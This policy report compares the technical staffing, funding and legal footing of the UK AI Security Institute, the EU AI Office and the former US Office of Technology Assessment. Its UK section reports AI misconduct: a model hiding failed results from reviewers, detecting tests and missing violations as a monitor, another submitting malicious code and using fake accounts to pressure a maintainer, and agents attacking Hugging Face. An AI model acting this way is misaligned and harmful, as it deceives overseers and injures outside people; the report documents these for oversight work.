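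These salaries are not high by American standards. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $188,500, slightly less than the $195,200 that IFP assumed for each employee of the US centre. The UK institute therefore has more staff because its budget is larger, not because it pays each specialist more.

The pay gap with industry depends on the offer, and shares make it harder to measure. In a hypothetical example, a company offers a Level 7 specialist £300,000 in salary and £200,000 a year in shares. The salary gap is £155,000, or about £133,000 if she counts the institute's pension contribution and the company makes none. Adding the shares raises the pay gap by £200,000, but she may have to wait years to sell them and cannot know what they will then be worth.

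Matching the salary in this example for 100 specialists would cost £15.5 million a year before tax and pension costs, or 23% of the institute's £66 million budget. That is expensive but possible. The main obstacle is probably that it is hard to pay some civil servants several times as much as their colleagues. Companies could also respond by raising their offers. Pay is only one influence on whether specialists stay, and the American financial regulator's experience is better evidence of the effect of pay.

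### Budget, headcount and attrition

Paying 100 people the Level 7 salary and pension contribution would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of the £66 million annual budget. The rest has to cover any further technical staff, administrators, policy staff, computing and research contracts. The institute also funds outside researchers and says its grants total more than £15 million. The original £100 million was a launch sum rather than a yearly budget, so the £66 million is not evidence of a cut.

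More money is on its way, though it is unclear how much will reach the institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the autumn Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The announcement does not divide the £700 million between these purposes, so the £66 million is still the best figure for the institute alone.

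The staffing figures are even less precise. The figure of "more than 100" technical staff would still be true if the number fell from 140 to 105. There appears to be no published attrition rate, and the government does not report how many of the first recruits remain. Outsiders can track only the departures of people senior enough to have a public profile.

### Who has left

In mid-2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. By the end of November neither held the same post, and Irving was no longer chief scientist.

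Irving gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to found a nonprofit to research alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as intended. He said he would continue to advise the institute. Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

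Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors by late November. The institute lists Yarin Gal, a professor, as a former research director.

It is encouraging that none of the announced destinations is an AI company and that Irving and Leung kept a connection with the institute, since advisers can pass on some of what they know even if they no longer run its work. But senior people are the most likely to announce and explain a move. The government usually doesn't issue a press release when a young engineer leaves for a company, and that engineer may be harder to replace than a director.

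The clearest moves to industry involve people who shaped British AI policy, not the institute's researchers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. He was also chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. In a letter of 4 September, published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a select committee raised concern about Clifford's "global lobbying role". Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, had already become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* recorded that he had met the company once in office, at a roundtable, and found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in expectation of the job.

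The institute lost little technical skill through these appointments, but they give a company it tests two advisers who know how ministers think and whom to call. A lobbyist can be useful to an employer without influencing any test result, because ministers decide whether testing stays voluntary. The select committee chair also asked in the letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough after a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and whether the government was considering legal requirements.

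### Access to models

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the UK's early access to models "really, really unique" in an interview cited in IT Pro's *Reports*, and said only the United States had the same access. In September 2026, the UK's access began to look less secure.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The opposition politician Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI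 models*, summarised Politico's report and asked both companies to confirm it, but neither had replied by publication.

The only stated reason came from a senior US official, who told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the same policy may explain the earlier case, and the word "withheld" could overstate Anthropic's reluctance. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, who reportedly also shared control of the US centre.

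The interruption ended for at least one model. On 2 December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which included results from tests it had carried out on models before their release. One of them was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The institute therefore had access to at least one major Anthropic model within about seven weeks of the September reports. It is not known whether American officials tested that model first, or how long the institute had with it.

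If it lost early access, the institute could still test models once companies released them, although the models' safeguards might prevent some of the most important tests. It could also examine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Tests of open models can therefore show roughly what the leading companies' systems could do some months ago, but the institute could not use them to warn ministers about a model due for release the following week.

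In the September dispute, the reported obstacle to voluntary access was a request from another government, whereas critics usually worry that a company will refuse to cooperate. An American developer that wants to help the institute may still give priority to the US government's requests.

Even full access before release might come late. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the institute's November letter to the prime minister, companies use their strongest models internally for months before outside testers see them, and never release some of them. During that time the models can help build their successors.

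### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. The next day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and the government published it. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the letter's main conclusion was that, if development continues as it is, AI could become more capable faster than people learn to supervise and control it. The directors added that they remained highly uncertain.

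De Zoete and Burnikell were particularly concerned about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They told the prime minister that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

The institute's staff tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. When they used it to check transcripts of another model's work, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The extra information made the AI reviewer worse, which matters for any plan to use AI to make up for a shortage of human reviewers.

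The institute, however, relied on developers for information about the automation of AI research. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. Anthropic's internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at once, and humans read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that an automatic monitor flagged. Outside tests of a finished model could not produce such figures. Checking them requires access to a company's records and staff as well as its models, and the institute has no power to demand either.

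As AI improves faster, the institute's engineers have to replace their tests more often, even if none of them leaves. The institute had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. If the institute built a set of tests whose hardest tasks were four times longer than current models can manage, models could complete them all after 16 months at the older rate, but after only ten months at a doubling time of five months.

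Running the tests safely has become harder as well. In July, during an institute exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The exercise gave the model internet access and ran with its cyber safeguards off. The institute said that no harm resulted and, to its credit, published an investigation in October. The episode shows that even a well-funded, experienced team can lose control of a test.

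Burnham responded to the letter quickly. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The letter was probably not the only cause, since he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Even so, a technical team reported an unwelcome conclusion to the head of government, who read parts of it aloud in Parliament within a day. Five months earlier, the US centre had lost permission to publish its model assessments.

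### How secure the arrangement is

Other governments have taken an interest in the British approach. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the institute as a blueprint for governments that lack technical understanding of AI. The institute has assembled a large staff, published regularly and stayed in operation under three prime ministers. It continued its work on loss of control after the government renamed it to stress security. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament at the time of the 
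change that risks might still come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

Much of this success depends on ministers choosing to listen. In July 2026, when Burnham was about to take office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Four months later Burnham was calling the institute "a global asset". Its legal position was the same on both dates, so its rise in importance came from events and one politician's judgement. A later prime minister could reverse that rise, and a minister could cut the institute's budget or merge it into another part of the department without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

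Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). The campaign group ControlAI says the government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. But when an MP asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar reply in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament). Narayan has since said that the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed the right mechanism.

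The institute has not asked for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published three weeks after the access dispute, says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. This caution is sensible in that companies may share more with researchers who cannot fine them, and some of those researchers might not have joined a regulator. It also serves the institute's own interests, because the institute would lose much of its early access if a few companies took offence. It is hard to tell from outside which consideration matters more.

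In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. A new law could protect the institute's existence and require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. It would do less about models that companies use only internally in the United States, and it could subject developers to conflicting British and American demands. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, which would help with internal models, but those experts would work alongside people who could offer them much better-paid jobs.

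A law could do more about publication. The prime minister currently decides whether the public sees a letter like the one of 29 November, and Burnham wanted people to read it. A legal duty to publish the institute's main findings, except for dangerous technical detail, would matter most under a prime minister who did not want the public to see them.

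## The EU AI Office and national AI authorities

The European Union has the kind of law that British ministers have only discussed. Its AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, with stricter rules for the most advanced models. The AI Office, a directorate of the European Commission since 2024, enforces these rules.

Companies largely judge for themselves whether they comply with the EU AI Act, and citizens have no right to sue under it. As *Regulating AI Agents* points out, this leaves supervision almost entirely to the AI Office and national authorities. If they lack the expertise to tell a sound safety report from a poor one, both their advice and their enforcement will be weak, and the law offers little other protection.

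### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask for source code and, in the most extreme case, have a model withdrawn from the EU market (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

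A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus left these powers intact. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in education and the courts, until 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. But it gave the AI Office more to supervise, including systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms.

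The Office prefers to start with technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". But it soon used its formal powers as well. On 24 August it sent model providers its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Judging the answers takes far more expertise than sending the requests.

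The Act is weaker before a model's release because it generally exempts testing at that stage. The July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face therefore fell into a grey area, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Companies must still tell the Commission once they realise that a model in development will fall under the stricter rules, so the Commission should at least know which of these models are coming.

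### Staff and vacancies

The Commission originally planned an office of 140 people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, 60 already worked for the Commission, which hoped to hire the other 80 by the end of 2025. In late 2025 the Office had about 125 staff, leaving 11% of the planned posts empty. By June 2026 it had more than 140, just before the Omnibus added to its duties.

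That total includes people who promote AI in robotics, health and other fields. Two of the Office's six units do most of the enforcement: AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance. Together they had 71 people in August, about half the Office, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told an MEP that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few weeks later, Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The difference could reflect departures or a different way of counting.

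Virkkunen's answer implies that the Office has at least about 21 technical staff (15% of the total). The actual number is almost certainly higher, because the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in 2024 alone. In August 2025, about 90 of the UK institute's 250 staff (36%) were technical.

The enforcement units are much smaller than several outsiders think they should be:

| Part of the Office | Staff in mid-2026 | Recommended size | Source of the recommendation |
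|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | 100 | Independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models |
| AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance | 71 | At least 200 | Axel Voss, a German MEP |
| All supervision of general-purpose models | No separate figure | At least 160 by 2030 | Pour Demain, a think tank |

These recommendations come from people who want strong enforcement, and none of them measures the workload. A comparison with METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, is more concrete. METR employs 30 people and works almost exclusively on the risks of AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The Office's safety unit is only slightly larger and must also deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of users.

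The Commission expects to add about 40 people to the two units in 2027. That would bring them to 111 if nobody left, still little more than half of what Voss recommends. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people, probably the same posts. The Commission had earlier planned to add 53 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). It is unclear whether the plan shrank or the Commission meant to find the rest elsewhere.

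### Six years at most

The new posts are for contract agents, who are temporary staff. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and a second satisfactorily, and pass a multiple-choice test.

The Commission places technology specialists, lawyers and operations specialists in the same pay category, Function Group IV, the highest of four for contract staff. This leaves little room to offer machine-learning engineers anything like the UK institute's technical allowance.

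The time limit has a large effect on experience, even if few people want to leave. Suppose that a share s of a team stays each year and that everyone must go after six years. Once hiring has settled into a steady pattern, the numbers of people in their first to sixth years are in the proportions 1, s, s², s³, s⁴ and s⁵. The last three groups have at least three years' service, and their share of the team simplifies to

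s³ ÷ (1 + s³)

| Staff who choose to leave each year | Three or more years' service, no time limit | Three or more years' service, six-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 42% |
| 25% | 42% | 30% |

A team with time-limited contracts that loses 10% of its staff voluntarily each year ends up with as little experience as a team with no time limit that loses 25%. Its total turnover is about 21% a year, because the limit also removes everyone who would have stayed. These figures assume that the whole team consists of contract agents. The Commission also employs permanent officials, who face no such limit, and a contract agent who wins a permanent post can stay.

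The limit also makes departures bunch together. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027 and 10% of the remaining recruits leave each year, about 21 will reach the limit in 2033. Some turnover is useful in a field that changes this quickly, and former AI Office staff could strengthen the national authorities, but they could equally go to the companies they have been supervising. Specialists who know they must leave also have less reason to learn skills useful only inside the Commission, as Gailmard and Patty's model predicts.

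### Transformer's account of the hiring problems

In September 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. Recent job advertisements offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the gap with the UK institute is smaller in take-home pay than in salary, but leading AI companies can pay technical staff millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

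The citizenship rule shrinks an already small pool of specialists. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that many of the best European specialists move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the national balance was an unspoken political wish rather than a formal rule.

Hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.) The 2026 recruitment round may be no faster. Applications closed on 8 September for jobs that will open during 2027, so successful candidates may wait four to 15 months. The Commission can postpone or cancel the posts, depending on the budget.

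Senior posts have stayed empty for longer. The Office's lead scientific adviser role was advertised as focusing on testing and evaluating models (Euronews, 2025). Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until about 19 months later. The Office also had no head of its safety unit when Transformer published its article.

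The Office has also had some success in recruiting. It hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, although at least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

Transformer reported that the Commission planned to address the shortage by recruiting another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought the Office to about 160. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed "more than 125" after 7 May 2026, and Virkkunen's June figure was also well short of 160. Either the Commission missed its target or a substantial number of people left.

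### Borrowing expertise

The AI Office also draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, almost a year after it called for applications. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission pays them for the tasks they carry out. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or associated countries in the European Economic Area. The other places let the Office consult people it could not hire as contract agents. The Commission lists 11 such members, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

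Members of the expert panel that supports the AI Office may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and their declarations of interest are public. The ban does not cover jobs they take afterwards.

A majority of the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. Members can also carry out evaluations themselves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), however, a member needs the support of a third of the panel to obtain information from a company, and the Office can still refuse. The panel therefore adds expertise but doesn't give anyone an independent way to check on the Office.

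The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and AI systems that help to improve themselves. Such meetings can gather excellent advice quickly, but part-time members can't follow a company's evidence from month to month. Separate expert bodies in nuclear safety have permanent staff for this work, whereas the panel depends on the AI Office and the Commission's research centre even for its secretariat.

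Paid contractors could do more of the sustained technical work. The Commission's 2026 recruitment call lists procurement and contract management among the tasks of its operations specialists, but neither the call nor the statement on the start of enforcement gives a budget for technical contractors. Money may not be the main constraint, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. Conflicts of interest are also harder to manage with contractors than with professors, because companies that are good at testing models may want AI developers as customers.

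### National authorities

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including most high-risk ones. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to set up a single contact point for this work, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one. This count comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It is a rough measure of readiness, since a country may have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission, or notified it before hiring anyone.

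Staffing figures are even scarcer. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units have combined. Smaller countries are unlikely to match that, and they are recruiting from the same pool of candidates as the AI Office.

Experience with financial technology suggests that the regulatory sandboxes these authorities must run will add to the strain. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* counts 19 member states with financial technology sandboxes, and suggests that a shortage of expertise, staff and money may have kept some of the others from setting one up. Sandboxes take a lot of work and directly help only the few companies that take part. AI sandboxes must be open to a broad range of applicants and keep up with demand, while the same authorities also advise companies, supervise them and enforce the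 law.

Sandboxes can also build technical capacity, because officials learn how new systems work by watching companies test them. But an authority that starts without any experts will learn mostly what the companies choose to explain. The scientific panel can help national authorities on request. The postponement of the high-risk rules also gives them 16 more months to prepare, but finance ministries may treat the delay as a reason to put off hiring.

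### What the legal mandate protects

The AI Act protects the AI Office's access to models far better than it protects its staffing. In September 2026, the UK institute's access reportedly depended on what the White House asked American companies to do. A similar White House request would not excuse a company from giving the Commission access to a model it already sold in the EU, although the company could delay releasing a new model there.

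The mandate also makes the work hard to abandon, because EU legislators would have to change the law. It gives less protection to the AI Office's team, because the powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the Office and could reorganise it or move its specialists elsewhere.

The comparison with Britain suggests that a legal mandate does little by itself to attract staff. In August 2025 the UK institute had about twice as many staff as the AI Office, although it had no legal mandate. It also had more freedom in setting nationality requirements and pay, while the Office had to follow the Commission's employment rules. As an enforcer, the Office also needs staff for work other than testing. Three of the four kinds of job in the 2026 recruitment call are legal or administrative.

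Still, legal duties give politicians a standard to judge staffing against. The MEP who questioned Virkkunen asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules, and the Commission advertised the 40 posts for 2027 to strengthen enforcement. The case for more staff is harder to make for the US centre, whose tasks come from a plan with no legal force. But political pressure has limits. In the autumn of 2026, Voss was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

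Weak technical capacity can also weaken an oversight body's mandate. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies that delay as a key reason the EU postponed the rules.

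## The US Office of Technology Assessment: closed by Congress in 1995

The UK institute has no founding law, and some of its supporters want one. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a founding law, but Congress still closed it in 1995. Congress had created OTA in October 1972 because legislators relied on government departments for technical advice about those departments' own plans. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS answers legislators' research questions and was itself a candidate to inherit OTA's work.

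OTA advised Congress and had no power over companies. It could require government departments to supply information, but its statute barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Its technical capacity therefore depended almost entirely on its staff and the outside experts they could call on.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set OTA's policies. The chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

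OTA's appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, but the 1992 appropriation was about 5% higher than the 1995 one after adjusting for inflation. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985. Official staffing figures then jumped to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, probably because OTA had begun to count contractors. In the 1995 debate on OTA's future, a supporter put the staff at 143 and an opponent at 203. OTA produced about 750 publications, including, by one senator's count, 50 major reports in 1994.

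### From request to report

A typical study went through six steps:

1. A committee chair requested it, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board.
2. The board chose which requests to accept and turned down those that would duplicate other work.
3. OTA assigned an in-house team, which often hired contractors early on to help define the questions.
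4. A panel of outside experts and interested groups advised the team, mostly without pay.
5. The staff wrote the report, sent it to outside reviewers and submitted it to the board, which checked that it was unbiased.
6. OTA released the report to Congress and the public at the same time, as The Scientist noted.

OTA's reports set out options, with arguments for and against each, and made no recommendations. The engineering professor Jon Peha contrasted this with the National Academies, whose expert panels usually try to agree on what Congress should do. OTA's approach suited the many legislators who didn't want to be told what to do, and it made the reports useful to both sides of an argument. Senator Edward Kennedy recalled that his opponents in a debate on medical malpractice had emphasized OTA's findings, and that he had seen no reason to challenge its impartiality.

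OTA consulted more than 5,000 outside experts a year, according to Senator Patty Murray in the Congressional Record (1995). Its own staff weighed the advice and wrote the conclusions, so they stayed in practice at judging evidence even with so much outside help.

### How Congress closed OTA

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and promised smaller government. In June the House considered a bill to fund Congress with no money for OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, proposed giving it $15 million and moving it into CRS. The House accepted his wording 228 to 201, then rejected the amended proposal 214 to 213. Democrats said that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The House voted again the next day, and the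 Congressional Record shows that the proposal passed 220 to 204. CRS's history mistakenly reports that it failed.

Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed $15 million to keep OTA independent. The Senate set his amendment aside 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, had already promised to fight for closure in those talks, although the House had voted to keep OTA. The negotiators agreed on 27 July to close OTA, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

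The final bill provided $6.1 million for an "orderly shutdown", including severance pay and the disposal of property, according to the Congressional Record of 6 September. CRS gives $3.6 million for that fiscal year. OTA was due to close on 29 September. The day before, Houghton (1995) thanked its more than 200 staff in *In Memoriam*.

Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, which would normally have required majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Ending OTA's funding was easier, because its supporters had to get both chambers to agree to an appropriation every year. They won in the House but still did not get the appropriation. The US centre is also an advisory body that depends on yearly appropriations, so it faces the same risk.

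The board offered little protection either. The House did not formally appoint its six members in 1995, so only the senators remained in place when OTA most needed defenders.

The surviving statute makes revival simpler because supporters don't have to pass a new law to re-establish OTA. Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States in 1995, then revived it in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million. Supporters of OTA tried the same route in 2019, when the House approved $6 million, but the final law included no money for the office. But the statute alone can't keep a team of specialists together while the office is unfunded.

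### The arguments for closure and the replies

OTA's opponents in the Senate mostly talked about money. Republicans wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own spending, and Senator Pete Domenici said that Congress should "set an example" for the country. Harry Reid, a Democrat, called OTA "a luxury". Its budget of about $22 million was 11% of the planned cut and roughly 1% of the bill.

Hollings's amendment weakened this argument because it took the $15 million from other accounts in the same bill, so keeping OTA would not have raised total spending. Opponents had a reasonable answer, since about $7 million of that would have come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and was already losing a quarter of its budget over two years.

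Defenders also said OTA paid for itself. According to Senator Chuck Grassley, its study of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration saved $368 million, almost 17 times OTA's annual budget. He also credited OTA with saving $60 billion on synthetic fuels, because Congress provided $20 billion instead of $80 billion after OTA testified that the larger sum was too high. That second claim is much harder to accept, since Congress could have had many other reasons to spend less.

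One argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated work GAO and CRS could do. Grassley replied that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA for scientific analysis. The Senate Appropriations Committee supported closure but also undermined the duplication argument. It opposed moving OTA's functions to CRS because the two bodies had very different purposes and methods, and it feared that a merger would damage CRS.

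A more serious criticism was that OTA was slow, and some of its supporters agreed. Reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Still, OTA's staff could answer urgent questions quickly when they already knew the subject. Within days of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, they briefed members on preventing terrorism, which OTA had covered in two reports, published in 1991 and 1992.

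Reid and Senator Connie Mack asked why OTA had written nothing about the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. Hollings answered in the Congressional Record that the relevant committee chairs supported the project and did not want a study. This was only a partial defence, because OTA's board or director could have started one. His answer also showed a weakness in OTA's design, which made it easiest to avoid the subjects on which powerful legislators least wanted independent advice.

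The accusation of bias went back to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of trying to discredit the plan and of disclosing highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the accuracy of OTA's study. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it. They commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage's paper also praised OTA's independence and quality control. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said it was clear from the evidence that the technology would not work as claimed, and that this was why OTA had said so.

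It is uncertain how much this dispute contributed to the closure. Senators who wanted to close OTA praised its work in the July debate, and Reid said it did "fine work". Several prominent Republicans, including Grassley, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, wanted to keep it. But opponents may have preferred to argue about money in public. According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it had been biased. An evenly split board could not remove that suspicion, because Democrats had controlled at least one chamber until OTA's final year, and both for most of that time.

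### What replaced it

No agency took over OTA's work in 1995. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. In 1999 CRS moved most of its science specialists into units covering subjects such as energy and health. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, thinks this diluted CRS's coverage of science policy, while CRS's managers believed it made their analysis more comprehensive.

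In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot technology assessment. GAO chose to assess the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial recognition, at the border. It followed its usual audit process and consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings organised with the National Academies. The report came out in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed.

Support for this work was irregular. A Senate committee proposed $1 million for three more studies the following year, but the final law did not include the money, and GAO carried out one study anyway. The House later rejected a plan for a $30 million assessment centre within GAO. Congress agreed on $2.5 million for fiscal year 2008, then gave GAO no direction on technology assessment for 2011 to 2014. From 2002 to April 2020, GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, published 16 technology assessments,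 fewer than one a year.

GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, at Congress's urging. The team started with 49 people and reached 116 in 2021, according to GAO (2022). The latest published figure, in GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), is a projection of 175 staff for 2025.

GAO's science team may have shrunk since then. GAO's appropriation has been flat since fiscal year 2024. Brown (2026) told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that GAO's total staff would fall to 3,210, or 10.2% below its level at the end of 2024, even if Congress granted the increase she requested. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees left in a first round of early retirements and buyouts, and that about 45 more had applied for the next. Neither source gives the number who worked on the science team.

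### How much Congress rebuilt

| | OTA, 1994–95 | GAO's science team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 permanent, about 200 with contractors | 175 (projected) |
| Staff with doctorates | 58% | 23% (41 people) |
| Output | About 50 major reports in 1994 | 32 technology assessments since 2019, plus shorter work |
| Congressional oversight | Its own board, split evenly between the parties | No separate board |
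| Funding | Its own appropriation | Part of GAO's appropriation |

GAO's team passed OTA's permanent staff in size some time after 2021, so replacing OTA's headcount took between 26 and 30 years. The team still has less scientific expertise. If Grassley's 58% referred to the 143 permanent staff, OTA had about 83 people with doctorates, twice as many as GAO's team. The team's 175 people don't all work on technology assessment, because the team also audits science programmes and writes guides to good practice.

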